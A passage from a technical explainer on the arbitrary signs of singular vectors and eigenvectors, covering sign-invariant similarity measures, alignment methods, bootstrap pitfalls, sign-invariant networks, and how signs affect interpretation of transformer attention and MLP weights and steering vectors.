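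The numbering of the atoms is also arbitrary, so the chosen direction shouldn't depend on it. No rule can meet this requirement for the vector (1, −1), because swapping the two atoms gives its negative, (−1, 1), and only the numbering distinguishes the two signs. Ma and colleagues prove that a vector is undecidable exactly when some reordering of its entries turns it into its negative. This means the vector has as many positive entries as negative ones at each absolute value.

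Their algorithm, MAP-sign, has a tunable constant. With that set to zero, it works as follows.

1. Group the entries by absolute value, starting with the largest.
2. Add up the entries in each group, keeping their signs.
3. Find the first group whose sum isn't zero, and choose the sign that makes this sum positive.
4. If every sum is zero, declare the vector undecidable.

For a vector proportional to (3, −3, 2, 2, −1), the largest-entry rule has a tie between 3 and −3. MAP-sign then uses the two 2s, whose sum is positive, and keeps the sign. For (3, −3, 2, −2), MAP-sign leaves the sign undetermined. If no two entries have the same absolute value, MAP-sign gives the same answer as the largest-entry rule.

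In three collections of molecules, between 2.2% and 3.0% of the eigenvectors had undecidable signs. Choosing signs for the others helped even though the rule isn't continuous. On the ZINC collection, one network had a prediction error of 0.120 with the full method, which also deals with repeated eigenvalues, and 0.131 without the sign step. SignNet, a network designed to ignore signs, had an error of 0.121 but took longer to train, with 109 hours on the largest collection compared with 63 for the fixed signs.

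Trained transformer weights almost never contain exact ties, so MAP-sign would assign a sign to nearly all of their singular vectors, including those whose sign a little noise would flip. A stable rule for such weights would have to leave the sign undefined whenever the margin that decides it is small. On the path W(t), this rule would give no sign in a band around 135°, so a change too small to cross the band could never reverse the sign.

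The drawback is that many vectors would get no sign. In the 768-dimensional illustration, if the required margin were twice the typical effect of a 6° turn, the largest-entry rule would leave nearly half of all random vectors without a sign, and the sum rule would leave about one in six.

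## How can singular vectors be compared when their signs are arbitrary?

If two SVDs return nearly the same singular vector with opposite signs, the difference between the vectors has a length of almost 2, the maximum for two unit vectors. Zhu and colleagues warn about this error, which can occur when comparing the weights of language models. An analyst can avoid it by using a measure that ignores signs, aligning the vectors to a reference first, or building a model whose output doesn't depend on the signs.

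### Measures that ignore the sign

Suppose training turns v = (1, 0) by 10°, and the SVD of the new matrix returns the flipped version, v′ = (−0.985, −0.174). Some common measures then give these values:

| Measure | With v′ as returned | After reversing v′ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of v′ − v | 1.992 | 0.174 |
| Cosine | −0.985 | 0.985 |
| Absolute cosine | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Squared cosine | 0.970 | 0.970 |
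| Shorter of v′ − v and v′ + v | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| Difference between projectors | 0.246 | 0.246 |

The last four all depend only on θ, the angle between the two lines, which is at most 90°:

- absolute cosine: |v′·v| = cos θ
- shorter difference: √(2 − 2|v′·v|) = 2 sin(θ/2)
- projector difference: ‖v′v′ᵀ − vvᵀ‖ = √2 sin θ, where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries

The absolute cosine is the easiest to read, but it barely changes at small angles. When the angle falls from 10° to 5°, it rises only from 0.985 to 0.996, while the other two distances roughly halve. The squared cosine is useful as a training loss because, unlike the absolute cosine, it is differentiable where the cosine is zero.

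Taking absolute values also raises the similarity expected by chance. The cosine between two random directions averages zero, but its absolute value averages 0.26 in ten dimensions and 0.029 in 768. An absolute cosine of 0.2 is therefore unremarkable for a table with ten columns but large for GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream.

Comparing the u's and the v's separately by absolute cosine discards their relative sign, but the product (u′·u)(v′·v) keeps it. Flipping both u and v, or both u′ and v′, leaves the product unchanged. The product is 1 when the rank-one terms uvᵀ and u′v′ᵀ are identical and −1 when they are opposite.

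To compare the spaces spanned by the first k vectors, we can put the old vectors in the columns of V and the new ones in the columns of V′. The singular values of VᵀV′ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two spaces. Reversing a column of V or V′ only changes the sign of a row or column of VᵀV′, which leaves its singular values unchanged. Rotating the vectors within either space also leaves them unchanged.

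Theorems about how far noise can move a singular vector also have to allow for the sign. Let E be the change in the matrix, with largest singular value ε. If ε is smaller than σ₁ − σ₂, a standard result called Wedin's theorem implies that, for both u₁ and v₁,

sin θ ≤ ε/(σ₁ − σ₂ − ε)

The shorter of v′ − v and v′ + v then has length at most √2 times this bound. No such bound can hold for v′ − v alone, since an SVD routine could return −v even if the matrix hadn't changed. For the earlier diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 and off-diagonal noise of 0.01, the bound on sin θ is 0.0101 and the true value is 0.0100. With entries of 1.001 and 0.999, the noise exceeds the gap, so the theorem gives no bound.

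### Overlaps in language models

Measuring the overlap between a model's weights and its activations also requires care with signs, because both sets of vectors have arbitrary signs. The preprint *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compares the right singular vectors vₖ of weight matrices with the eigenvectors fⱼ of the activation covariance, which are the directions in which a layer's inputs vary. It defines the overlap for each vₖ as the largest value of vₖ·fⱼ over all the eigenvectors.

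The printed formula has no absolute value. If vₖ were exactly −f₃, its product with f₃ would be −1 and its products with the other eigenvectors would be zero, so a perfect match would score zero. Using |vₖ·fⱼ| instead gives the correct score of 1.

Leaving out the absolute value can only lower an overlap, so the high overlaps that Staats and colleagues report would be at least as high with it. In one MLP matrix of the language model BERT, overlaps were above 0.5 for vectors whose singular values fell above or below the range that random matrix theory predicts for a matrix of random numbers. A random vector in the same 768 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.12 with the absolute value.

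The reported overlap was negligible for an attention output matrix in another model, Pythia. Omitting the absolute value is unlikely to explain this result, because it would hide only about half of the matches if the signs were random.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* reports that a few directions in a model's weights often line up with concepts the model uses. An absolute cosine can support this kind of claim, but it can't show whether the concept lies along the singular vector v or along −v.

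Lists of tokens need a different measure. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) studies gradients, which determine how training changes a model's weights. It writes each gradient matrix as a sum with one term per prompt token, where each term is a column vector times a row vector. These vectors needn't be orthonormal, so they aren't singular vectors, but as with singular vectors, reversing the signs of both vectors in a term leaves the term unchanged.

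In one example, GPT-2 medium is edited so that it completes "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris" instead of "Barcelona". The second MLP matrix in layer 14 has 4,096 neurons, but the prompt has only six tokens, so the change to each neuron is a combination of the same six vectors. The vector for the last token, "for", has "Paris" among its lowest-scoring tokens. The neurons that change most have "Paris" at the top of their token lists, while some with medium-sized changes have it at the bottom.

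Comparing only the top tokens would miss the connection between lists that are nearly reversed. Katz and colleagues therefore count the tokens that two vectors share among their top 100, then multiply one vector by −1 and count again. If the second count is higher, they plot it as a negative number, so counts of 3 and 80 would give −80.

The minus sign is meaningful here because a neuron with a negative activation writes the opposite of its vector. Training therefore raises the score of "Paris" by adding the "Paris" direction to the vectors of neurons with positive activations and subtracting it from the vectors of those with negative ones. With singular vectors from two separate SVDs, the minus sign could come from the software's arbitrary choice of signs, so only the absolute value of the overlap would be reliable.

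Training subtracts the gradient, so the tokens that training promotes are at the bottom of the list for these vectors. Katz and colleagues therefore read the bottom of the list for the second MLP matrix.

Their token projection also includes the model's final normalisation step, which in GPT-2 adds a fixed vector, so even a vector of zeros has top tokens (a comma, "the" and "and"). Multiplying a vector by −1 doesn't change the sign of this fixed vector, so the token ranking isn't exactly reversed. It would be if the projection only multiplied by the unembedding matrix.

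### Aligning to a reference

Averages and differences need actual vectors, not just the angles between them. We can get vectors with matching signs by choosing a reference pair (u, v) and computing

s = sign(v′·v)

We then replace (u′, v′) with (su′, sv′), using s = 1 if the dot product is zero. The reference could come from the full dataset, an earlier model or an earlier run. Its own sign is still arbitrary, but every other vector's sign is set relative to it.

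Zhu and colleagues use this approach in ISO-Merger, a method for combining several specialised language models trained from the same base model. For each weight matrix, ISO-Merger compares each specialist's singular pairs with those of the base, position by position. It multiplies both vectors in the specialist's pair by the sign of u′·u, then subtracts the base vectors. It then combines the differences from all the specialists and builds a new matrix with the base model's singular values.

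Without the alignment, a flipped sign would make the merged model move in the opposite direction from the specialist. Suppose the base vector is u = (1, 0) and the specialist's vector is (0.995, 0.1). The difference is (−0.005, 0.1), but if the SVD returned the specialist's vector flipped, the difference would be (−1.995, −0.1). ISO-Merger next removes the part that would change the vector's length, which here is the part along u. This eliminates the false difference of almost 2 but leaves (0, −0.1) instead of (0, 0.1).

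In one test, Zhu and colleagues merged specialist models for coding, tool use and long-context memory. ISO-Merger averaged 63.8 over ten scores, compared with 62.9 for the best other method and 49.9 for the base model. These figures are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the sign alignment contributed.

Using only u′·u could cause trouble if u has changed much more than v. Suppose u′·u = −0.02 and v′·v = 0.9. The rule would flip the pair because of a tiny negative number, and v′ would then point almost opposite to v. We can use both vectors by choosing the s that minimises

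|su′ − u|² + |sv′ − v|² = 4 − 2s(u′·u + v′·v)

The best s is therefore the sign of u′·u + v′·v, which leaves the pair unchanged in this example. The two rules agree when both vectors have moved only a little. Zhu and colleagues found that the directions with the smallest singular values were less stable across specialists, and ISO-Merger discards the changes in the last 10% of these directions.

### When singular vectors swap places or mix

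Sign alignment is valid only if each new vector corresponds to the old vector in the same position. If the diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix change from 1.01 and 1 to 1 and 1.01, its first right singular vector changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The dot product of the old and new vectors is zero, so their difference has length about 1.41 with either sign.

If the order of the singular vectors may have changed, we have to match them before aligning their signs. The path-following method of Mehrmann and Rath matches each old vector to the new one with the largest absolute dot product. When several vectors change at once, two old vectors might be matched to the same new one. An assignment algorithm prevents this by finding the one-to-one matching with the largest sum of absolute dot products.

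Matching doesn't help if the vectors have mixed. Suppose the old ones are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the new ones are (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Every old vector has an absolute cosine of 0.71 with every new one, although both pairs span the same plane. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment deals with this by finding the orthogonal matrix Q that makes V′Q as close as possible to V:

1. Compute M = V′ᵀV.
2. Find its SVD, M = PDRᵀ.
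3. Set Q = PRᵀ.

In this example, V′Q equals V exactly. Sign alignment is the special case in which Q is diagonal with entries of 1 and −1. Aligning singular pairs requires the same Q for the u's and the v's, which we can find by replacing M with U′ᵀU + V′ᵀV. When Q is diagonal, this gives the rule based on u′·u + v′·v.

ISO-Merger aligns the signs but doesn't resolve the rotations that equal singular values allow. If the singular values differ, rotating both sets of vectors by Q gives

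U′ΣV′ᵀ = (U′Q)(QᵀΣQ)(V′Q)ᵀ

After rotation, the middle factor is generally no longer diagonal, so the rotated vectors aren't singular pairs. Rotation therefore makes sense only within groups of vectors with nearly equal singular values, unless the aim is just to compare subspaces.

Procrustes alignment can also hide real differences. If V and V′ each contain all 768 right singular vectors of a 768 × 768 matrix, some Q turns V′ into V exactly, even if the two original matrices are unrelated. A close match is evidence of similarity only when the vectors span a small part of the space.

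Projectors remove the need to choose Q. Zhu and colleagues use them to test whether reinforcement learning keeps a model's old input or output directions. Let U and V contain the leading singular vectors before training, and let W′ be the trained matrix, truncated to the same number of terms. The closest matrix to W′ whose outputs all lie in the old output space is UUᵀW′, and the closest that uses only the part of each input in the old input space is W′VVᵀ. In the model that went through two stages of training, UUᵀW′ left 45% of the weight change unexplained and W′VVᵀ left 42%.

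These results suggest that training changed both the input and output directions of the matrices. The same problems of sign, order and mixing arise when comparing CLIP's weights, or token lists from base and instruction-tuned models.

### Cross-validation and the bootstrap

Statisticians faced these problems long before anyone compared language models. In 1982, Eastment and Krzanowski proposed a way to choose how many principal components to keep. To predict the entry in row i and column j, their method takes the v's from an SVD computed without row i and the u's from one computed without column j, so neither SVD uses the entry being predicted.

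Because the two vectors come from different SVDs, their signs may not match. Suppose a component should contribute 2.4 to an entry. With mismatched signs, it contributes −2.4, an error of 4.8. Leaving the component out would give an error of 2.4, and a quarter of the squared error. The method could therefore reject a real component because of a sign flip.

Eastment and Krzanowski added a parity check to correct such mismatches, though Bro and colleagues call it ad hoc. The general remedy is to match the signs of both sets of vectors to those in the SVD of the complete table before multiplying them.

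The bootstrap has a similar problem, as Bro and colleagues found with their fluorescence spectra. Suppose a loading's values across resamples are normally distributed around 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The middle 95% should run from about 0.30 to 0.50. If half the resamples return the component with its sign flipped, the values cluster around both 0.40 and −0.40, and the interval runs from −0.48 to 0.48. Because the interval includes zero, the analyst might conclude that the variable plays no part in the component, although no resample gave a loading close to zero.

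Even a few flips can widen the interval. If 2% of the resamples are flipped, the interval still starts at about 0.27. At 3%, the flipped results fill the lowest 2.5%, so the interval starts at about −0.35.

Taking the absolute value of each loading causes the opposite error. If the true loading is zero and the standard deviation is the same, the absolute values give an interval from about 0.002 to 0.11. This interval excludes zero, so a variable with no effect appears to have one. The analyst should instead either flip the whole vector or leave it unchanged, for example based on the sign of its dot product with the component from the full dataset.

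This alignment also biases the average toward the reference. Suppose a component is pure noise, so that each resample gives a random direction in ten dimensions. Reversing every vector that has a negative dot product with the reference puts them all on the reference's side, and their average is about 0.26 times the reference vector. A loading of 0.9 in the reference would average 0.23, even though the resamples carry no information about it. Comparing the spread of the angles with the spread for random vectors would show that the component is unstable.

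### Networks that ignore signs

Developers can train a neural network to ignore the signs of singular vectors or eigenvectors in its input by flipping the signs at random in each training example while keeping the correct output the same. Twenty vectors have about a million combinations of signs, so training covers only some of them, and the network may still respond differently to the rest.

SignNet, the sign-ignoring network that Ma and colleagues used for comparison, builds the property into its structure. It processes both versions of each vector with the same subnetwork φ and adds the results:

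φ(v) + φ(−v)

Reversing the sign of v only swaps the two terms in φ(v) + φ(−v), so the sum stays the same. The subnetwork φ has to be nonlinear, because a linear one would give φ(−v) = −φ(v) and the sum would always be zero.

For example, let φ add up the entries of v and replace a negative total with zero. For v = (1, 1), φ(v) is 2 and φ(−v) is 0. For v = (1, −1), both are 0. The network can therefore tell these vectors apart, while taking the absolute value of each entry would turn both into (1, 1).

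For a singular pair, the corresponding formula is φ(u, v) + φ(−u, −v). Applying the original formula to u and v separately would also discard their relative sign, so the network couldn't distinguish σuvᵀ from −σuvᵀ.

Some networks need signs to match only between neighbouring points. Johnson, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *VDW-GNNs*, develop one for data such as wind measurements, where each location has a vector attached. Their method gives every location its own set of axes, which are the left singular vectors of a matrix of offsets to nearby locations. To combine the vectors at locations i and j, it uses the matrix

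Oᵢⱼ = UᵢUⱼᵀ

where the columns of Uᵢ and Uⱼ are the two sets of axes. If both locations have east and north as their axes, Oᵢⱼ leaves a wind vector unchanged. If the SVD at j returns west instead of east, Oᵢⱼ turns an east wind into a west wind.

Johnson and colleagues keep arbitrary signs from changing Oᵢⱼ by reversing an axis at j when its dot product with the matching axis at i is negative. Reversing the axis at i then reverses the matching axis at j too, so Oᵢⱼ stays the same without a standard sign for each axis.

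As printed, the rule requires every axis at i to have a non-negative dot product with every axis at j, which is usually impossible. Suppose the axes at i are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those at j are turned by 30°, giving (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87). The second axis at j has a negative product with (1, 0) and a positive one with (0, 1). Reversing it swaps the signs, so one product is always negative. The rule works if it is applied only to matching axes, first with first and second with second.

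Pairwise alignment can still be inconsistent among three locations. Suppose their first axes point at 0°, 60° and 120°. The first and second have a positive dot product, as do the second and third, but the first and third have a negative one. Converting a vector directly from the first location to the third therefore involves a sign flip, while converting it through the second doesn't. A lemma in the paper treats the direct and two-step conversions as equal, which requires the signs to be consistent among any three locations. They are consistent if each step turns the matching axes by less than 45°, because the first and third axes are then less than 90° apart.

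## What does the sign mean in a transformer's weights?

A singular pair in a transformer's weights encodes two rules. An input along the read vector v makes the component write along u, and an input along −v makes it write along −u. Flipping the signs of both vectors changes only which rule we list first. The inputs determine which rule applies and how often, so researchers have to look at activations or labelled examples to give the sign a meaning.

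### Two rules in one pair

We can separate the two rules with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Any number a equals ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a), so

σ(v·x)u = σ ReLU(v·x)u + σ ReLU(−v·x)(−u)

Each term on the right is a simple neuron. The first reads v and writes u, and the second reads −v and writes −u. At most one is active for a given input. Flipping the signs of u and v together swaps the two neurons.

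In the four-token example, if v₁·x is negative for every input the model receives, the term always raises the score of "cold", even though the token list for u₁ starts with "hot". For this reason, *Traveling Words* (2023), which treats an OV matrix as a store of keys and the values they retrieve, counts two possible pairs for each singular value, (u, v) and (−u, −v).

The sign of a ReLU neuron's input weights is not arbitrary, because reversing both its input and output weights changes what it computes. Suppose the input weights are (1, 0) and the output weights are (0, 1). For the input (2, 0), the pre-activation is 2 and the neuron outputs (0, 2). If we reverse both sets of weights, the pre-activation becomes −2, ReLU turns it into zero, and the neuron outputs (0, 0).

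Many newer models, including Llama, OLMo and Gemma, use gated neurons, which restore part of the sign ambiguity. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron with two sets of input weights, g and w. Its activation is Swish(g·x)(w·x), where Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When g·x is strongly positive, the neuron adds its output vector to the stream if w·x is positive and subtracts it if w·x is negative. As with a pair of singular vectors, reversing both w and the output vector changes nothing, but reversing g does have an effect because g controls when the neuron is active.

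### OV matrices: reinforcing or suppressing a direction

In an OV matrix, a singular vector pair writes along the direction it reads if u·v is positive and against it if u·v is negative, whether the SVD returns (u, v) or (−u, −v). If the input is exactly v, the output is σu, whose component along v is σ(u·v). The other pairs add nothing because their read vectors are perpendicular to v. If the input is −v, the output is −σu, whose component along −v is also σ(u·v).

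The earlier matrix S, with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), has one pair of each kind. For the first pair, S maps (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (−1, −1) to (−3, −3). For the second, it maps (1, −1) to (−1, 1) and (−1, 1) to (1, −1).

An attention head usually writes at a different position from the one it reads, so a positive u·v means the head copies a direction to the attending token, and a negative u·v means it writes the opposite direction there. Writing the opposite direction suppresses something only if the attending token's residual stream already contains the original direction. When u·v is close to zero, the head turns one direction into an unrelated one. In GPT-2 small, a value such as −0.03 isn't evidence of suppression, because the cosine between two random directions is typically about that large in absolute value.

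Gerstner and Schütze classify a gated neuron by the corresponding cosine, between w and the output vector. It is an "enrichment" type if the cosine is above 0.5 and a "depletion" type if it is below −0.5. In one of their illustrations, w and the output vector both lie along the direction for the next token "review". With the gate on, an enrichment neuron adds more of whichever the stream contains, "review" or "minus review", and a depletion neuron adds the opposite.

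In all 12 language models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the median cosine was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. They measured neurons, so we can't assume that OV matrices follow the same pattern. But their result shows that the relative sign, which we can measure from the weights without choosing a sign convention, can vary systematically with depth.

### QK matrices: matches at either end

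In a QK matrix, each pair adds σ(u·x)(v·y) to the score between an attending token x and another token y. With σ = 5, four combinations of readings give these contributions:

| u·x | v·y | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 30 |
| −2 | −3 | 30 |
| 2 | −3 | −30 |
| −2 | 3 | −30 |

Matching the negative ends of both u and v raises attention as much as matching both positive ends. Flipping the signs of u and v together swaps the first row with the second and the third with the fourth. Anyone who describes one end of u must therefore pair it with the same end of v.

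Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, follow this rule when they interpret heads in Llama 3.2-1B. Their tool uses a language model to describe the text that activates a direction. For the first QK pair of one head in layer 2, they report the negative end on both sides. The query end responds to years and numbers, and the key end to the strings "pre" and "post". If they had combined −u with +v, they would have described tokens that the head tends not to connect. The descriptions predicted activations well, scoring 0.96 and 1.00 out of 1, but they warn that such tools can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions.

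The sign of a whole contribution, unlike that of a single reading, doesn't depend on the SVD routine. *Beyond Components* reports contributions for head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, on prompts in which one person gives something to another. One QK pair added an average of 3.52 to the scores of entities such as "Jerry" and −4.44 to those of action words such as "went". These signs depend on both the attending and the attended token. If the attending token had the opposite reading along u, the same pair would favour "went" over "Jerry".

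Zero is also less important on the key side than the table suggests. The model converts scores into attention with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number to v·y for every token changes all the scores for a given query by the same amount, so attention stays the same. Suppose σ = 1, u·x = −2, and two tokens have v·y equal to 1 and 4. Their scores are −2 and −8, so the head attends more to the first token, although both key readings are positive. A query with a negative reading gives the most attention to the tokens with the lowest key readings, whatever their signs.

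*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* accounts for this by using relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. In the example, the first token's relative attention is −2 − (−8) = 6. We can split relative attention into one contribution per singular pair, and flipping the signs of both vectors in a pair doesn't change its contribution.

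The symmetry between the two ends is easiest to see when a matrix is multiplied by the same vector on both sides. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) studies gated neurons without the Swish function. For any chosen output, such a layer computes a sum of terms λ(v·x)², where each v is an eigenvector and λ is its eigenvalue. Since v·x is squared, inputs along v and −v give the same result.

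In one test, a network had to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or the same image with light and dark swapped. A single eigenvector was enough for the task. It matched the handwritten 1 with one sign and the swapped image with the other, so an analyst who described only one sign would have missed half of what the network had learned.

### How studies of QK matrices treat the two ends

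Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, apply the SVD to transformers that process images, where each token is a small patch. Their main measurement is the cosine between u and v, averaged over a head's pairs and weighted by σ, which doesn't depend on a sign convention. In 16 models, this average was generally high in early layers, where patches attend to similar patches, and lower in deeper layers, where patches attend more to other objects or the background. In some models it rose again in the last few layers.

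To interpret individual vectors, Pan and colleagues count −u and −v as features too, citing the sign ambiguity. Their example images, however, come only from the positive end of each vector. For each pair, they show the eight images with the largest product of the highest query reading and the highest key reading. In one pair, a fish or another object in someone's hand attends to the person. Flipping both signs would rank the images by their lowest readings instead and could select a different eight. An analyst who wants examples of both ends needs to run the search twice, once for each sign.

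*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* uses a small artificial model in which the features are known. Each token is a sum of feature vectors multiplied by strengths between 0 and 1. A head was trained to attend when the attending token contained feature w₀ and the other token contained feature w₁. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value, with u along the line of w₀ and v along the line of w₁.

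The SVD may reverse both u and v, so the cosines of u with w₀ and of v with w₁ are either both positive or both negative. The paper therefore reports absolute values in its robustness tests. This model still has a natural sign, because feature strengths can't be negative. Training also made w₀ and w₁ perpendicular to the other features, so no other feature points along −w₀ or −w₁. If u points along w₀, a token that contains w₀ has a positive reading and a token without it has a reading near zero.

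Without the attention head, the same model instead arranged 20 features in 10 dimensions as 10 opposite pairs, with one feature at each end of a line. Which end of each line to call positive is arbitrary.

### Orienting a pair by its average write

The artificial example suggests a rule for OV matrices that uses the model's activations. Over a set of inputs, the average write of a singular pair is

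E[σ(v·x)u] = σE[v·x]u

where E denotes the average. A joint flip reverses both E[v·x] and u, so the average write doesn't depend on the signs that the SVD returned. We can therefore keep the pair if E[v·x] is positive and flip it if E[v·x] is negative. The write vector u then points the way the pair writes on average. The rule is also independent of the coordinate axes, because rotating the residual stream rotates v and x together.

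For an attention head, x must be the attention-weighted average of the stream vectors at earlier positions, because that is what the head reads. A plain average over all tokens would give too much weight to tokens that receive little or no attention.

The rule works poorly when the mean is close to zero. Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.02. With 1,000 independent readings, the standard error of the mean is 0.03, so another sample could easily give the opposite sign. With 100,000 readings, the error falls to 0.003 and the sign is reliable. But if the readings follow a normal distribution, 49% of them are still negative, so the model uses both rules almost equally often. If the analyst has centred the activations first, as PCA does, the mean is zero except for rounding error, which then determines the sign.

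A large mean can also be misleading. Pan and colleagues found that the embeddings of unrelated images had a positive cosine on average in every model they examined, so the embeddings share a component. If v aligns with this component, the pair writes nearly the same vector for every input. That vector can act as a bias for later layers, while the variation around it carries the information about the input.

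Two alternatives are to follow the majority of the readings or their skewness, which usually favours the longer tail. The three rules can disagree:

| Readings v·x | Mean | Majority | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at −1, 10% at 6 | flip | flip | keep |
| 90% at −1, 10% at 12 | keep | flip | keep |
| 70% at 1, 30% at −2 | keep | keep | flip |

The majority rule describes the typical input and doesn't depend on the size of the readings. Skewness is unaffected by a constant shift, so it suits a pair that responds strongly to something rare. But it depends on the cubes of the deviations from the mean, so a few extreme tokens can determine it. Of the three, only the mean matches the direction of the average write.

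None of these rules transfers directly to a QK matrix. The average of (u·x)(v·y) is the same for both versions of the pair, so we can't use it to choose between them. We could use the mean of u·x or the mean of v·y, but the two may have opposite signs. We could instead add up the contributions from positive-positive and negative-negative matches separately, then choose the version in which the positive-positive total is larger.

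### Signed readings in GPT-2 small

*Beyond Components* provides readings from a real model, GPT-2 small. It decomposes the model's attention and MLP matrices and multiplies each singular value by a mask between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the originals while pushing as many masks as possible towards zero.

The study tests the model on three tasks: identifying who receives something in a sentence with two names, completing a year so that it is later than an earlier one, and supplying a pronoun, such as "he" after "So David is a really great friend, isn't". On the pronoun task, the masks removed 97% of the singular directions, and the reduced model still matched the original's prediction in 86% of cases. On the year task, it did so in only 33%. A mask scales a whole term, so flipping the signs of both its singular vectors doesn't affect these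 results.

The signs become important in the study's analysis of individual OV pairs. For each pair, the study lists the write vector's top tokens and the average reading on prompts that call for "he" and on prompts that call for "she". Four of the pairs follow.

| Location | Top tokens | Mean reading, "he" prompts | Mean reading, "she" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 7, second pair | His, his, He | 0.115 | −0.453 |
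| Layer 10, head 9, first pair | her, she, She | −0.273 | 0.652 |
| Layer 11, head 7, first pair | herself, Her, her | 0.755 | 0.774 |
| Layer 9, head 7, first pair | their, Their, they | −0.334 | −0.174 |

The pair in the first row applies both of its rules, writing towards "his" on "he" prompts and away from it on "she" prompts. The second write is about four times as large. With equal numbers of each prompt, the mean is −0.17, so the average-write rule would flip the pair and put the old bottom tokens at the top. If more than 80% of the prompts were "he" prompts, the mean would be positive and the rule would keep the pair's sign. The sign under this rule therefore depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model.

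The third pair has the largest mean but hardly distinguishes the two groups. Its singular value, 22.07, is also the largest listed, yet training set its mask almost to zero. It appears to write a nearly constant vector. The last pair has negative readings in both groups, so on average it writes away from "their" in this task, although its top tokens alone might suggest that the head promotes "their".

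### Swapping the readings

The study then tests whether the readings affect the model's answer. For each gender-related pair, it replaces the reading on a "he" prompt with the average reading from "she" prompts, and vice versa. If a is the old reading and a′ the new one, it adds (a′ − a)σ times the write vector to the stream after the last layer.

On "he" prompts, "he" originally scored 2.53 higher than "she". After the swap it scored 1.10 lower, and 83.5% of the "he" predictions changed to "she". On "she" prompts, the lead of "she" over "he" fell from 2.84 to 1.01, but only 4.7% of the "she" predictions changed to "he". The readings clearly carry information about gender, but on "she" prompts swapping them usually isn't enough to outweigh the rest of the model.

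The paper also reports flipping every prediction, but only by amplifying the singular values used in the swap. Doubling them changed 100% of the "he" predictions and 67% of the "she" predictions, and multiplying them by five changed 100% of both. With the values multiplied by 20, the correct pronoun trailed by more than 40 points, far more than it had ever led by. Amplified swaps show that the write vectors can control the pronoun, but they are weaker evidence about how the model normally chooses it.

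The swap changes the size of each reading as well as its sign. In the first row of the table, it replaces 0.115 with −0.453. A more specific test of the sign would replace 0.115 with −0.115.

A joint flip doesn't affect the experiment if the same SVD supplies both the vectors and the averages. But if someone uses the published averages with a new SVD that returns the first pair flipped, the reading on a "he" prompt becomes −0.115. Replacing it with the published −0.453 changes it by −0.338. Because the write vector has also reversed, the intervention adds 0.338σ along the original "he" direction instead of subtracting 0.568σ, so an intervention meant to produce "she" would strengthen "he".

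### Choosing the sign from labels

Researchers who steer language models also have to orient vectors with arbitrary signs. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream as it runs. One way to find such a vector is to collect activations for pairs of contrasting texts, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and take the first principal component of the differences. This component is a right singular vector of the centred matrix of differences, so it may point towards either kind of text.

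*Representation Engineering* (2023) uses this method for concepts such as honesty. It normalises each difference, computes the first component, and chooses its sign by comparing the texts' scores with binary labels. The printed formula multiplies the vector by sign(s), where s is an individual text. Read literally, this would give different texts different vectors, but the whole set needs one sign. One way to choose it is to count the pairs in which the text with the positive label has the higher score, and flip the vector if they are fewer than half.

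*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a more explicit procedure. Its vector is meant to move a model from slow to fast thinking.

1. Take about 4,000 pairs of slow and fast responses to mathematics problems.
2. For half of them, compute the difference from slow to fast. For the other half, compute it from fast to slow.
3. Find the first principal component of all the differences together.
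4. Average the scores of the slow-to-fast differences. If the average is negative, multiply the component by −1.

Step 2 matters because PCA subtracts the mean. If every difference ran from slow to fast, centring would remove the average of that change, which the method is meant to find. The centred scores would also average zero, so the test in step 4 would measure only rounding error. Reversing half of the differences avoids both problems, but it makes the full set nearly symmetric around zero, so the sign has to be determined from the labels instead of the overall mean.

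We can orient singular vectors of weights in the same way. With "he" as the positive label, we would keep the signs of the first pair in the table, because its mean reading is higher on "he" prompts than on "she" prompts. A constant shared by both groups doesn't affect the difference between their means, and changing the proportion of "he" prompts doesn't change its expected sign. The positive end then has a definite meaning, but only relative to the chosen label. For the pair in layer 11, the two means differ by only 0.019, so the label gives little reason to prefer either sign.

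A wrong sign reverses a vector's effect. If a vector distinguishes honest from dishonest texts with 90% accuracy, its negative does so with 10% accuracy. Adding a reversed speed vector would push the model towards slow thinking. If a method steers ten layers with equal effect and three of the vectors have the wrong sign, those three cancel three of the others and leave four-tenths of the intended effect. This partial failure is harder to notice, because the model's behavior still shifts in the intended direction.

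Labelled pairs that weren't used to choose the vector can reveal these errors. The thinking-speed study set aside about 2,000 pairs to check whether the component separated the two kinds of difference. Accuracy far below 50% means the component separates them but has the wrong sign, while accuracy near 50% means it doesn't separate them, so reversing it won't help.

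## Which end do researchers read when they project onto token embeddings?

Researchers who turn singular vectors into lists of tokens usually read only the top of each list, and the SVD routine's arbitrary choice of sign determines which end of the vector that is. This does little harm if they want to show that some vectors are readable, but it can mislead them when they count the readable vectors, compare two models, or search a model for unwanted content.

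### The original procedure

In 2022, two interpretability researchers applied token projection to the singular vectors of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks, each with 16 attention heads and an MLP. They worked from the weights alone, without running the model:

1. Take an OV matrix or one of the two MLP matrices and compute its SVD.
2. Keep the singular vectors that have as many entries as the residual stream.
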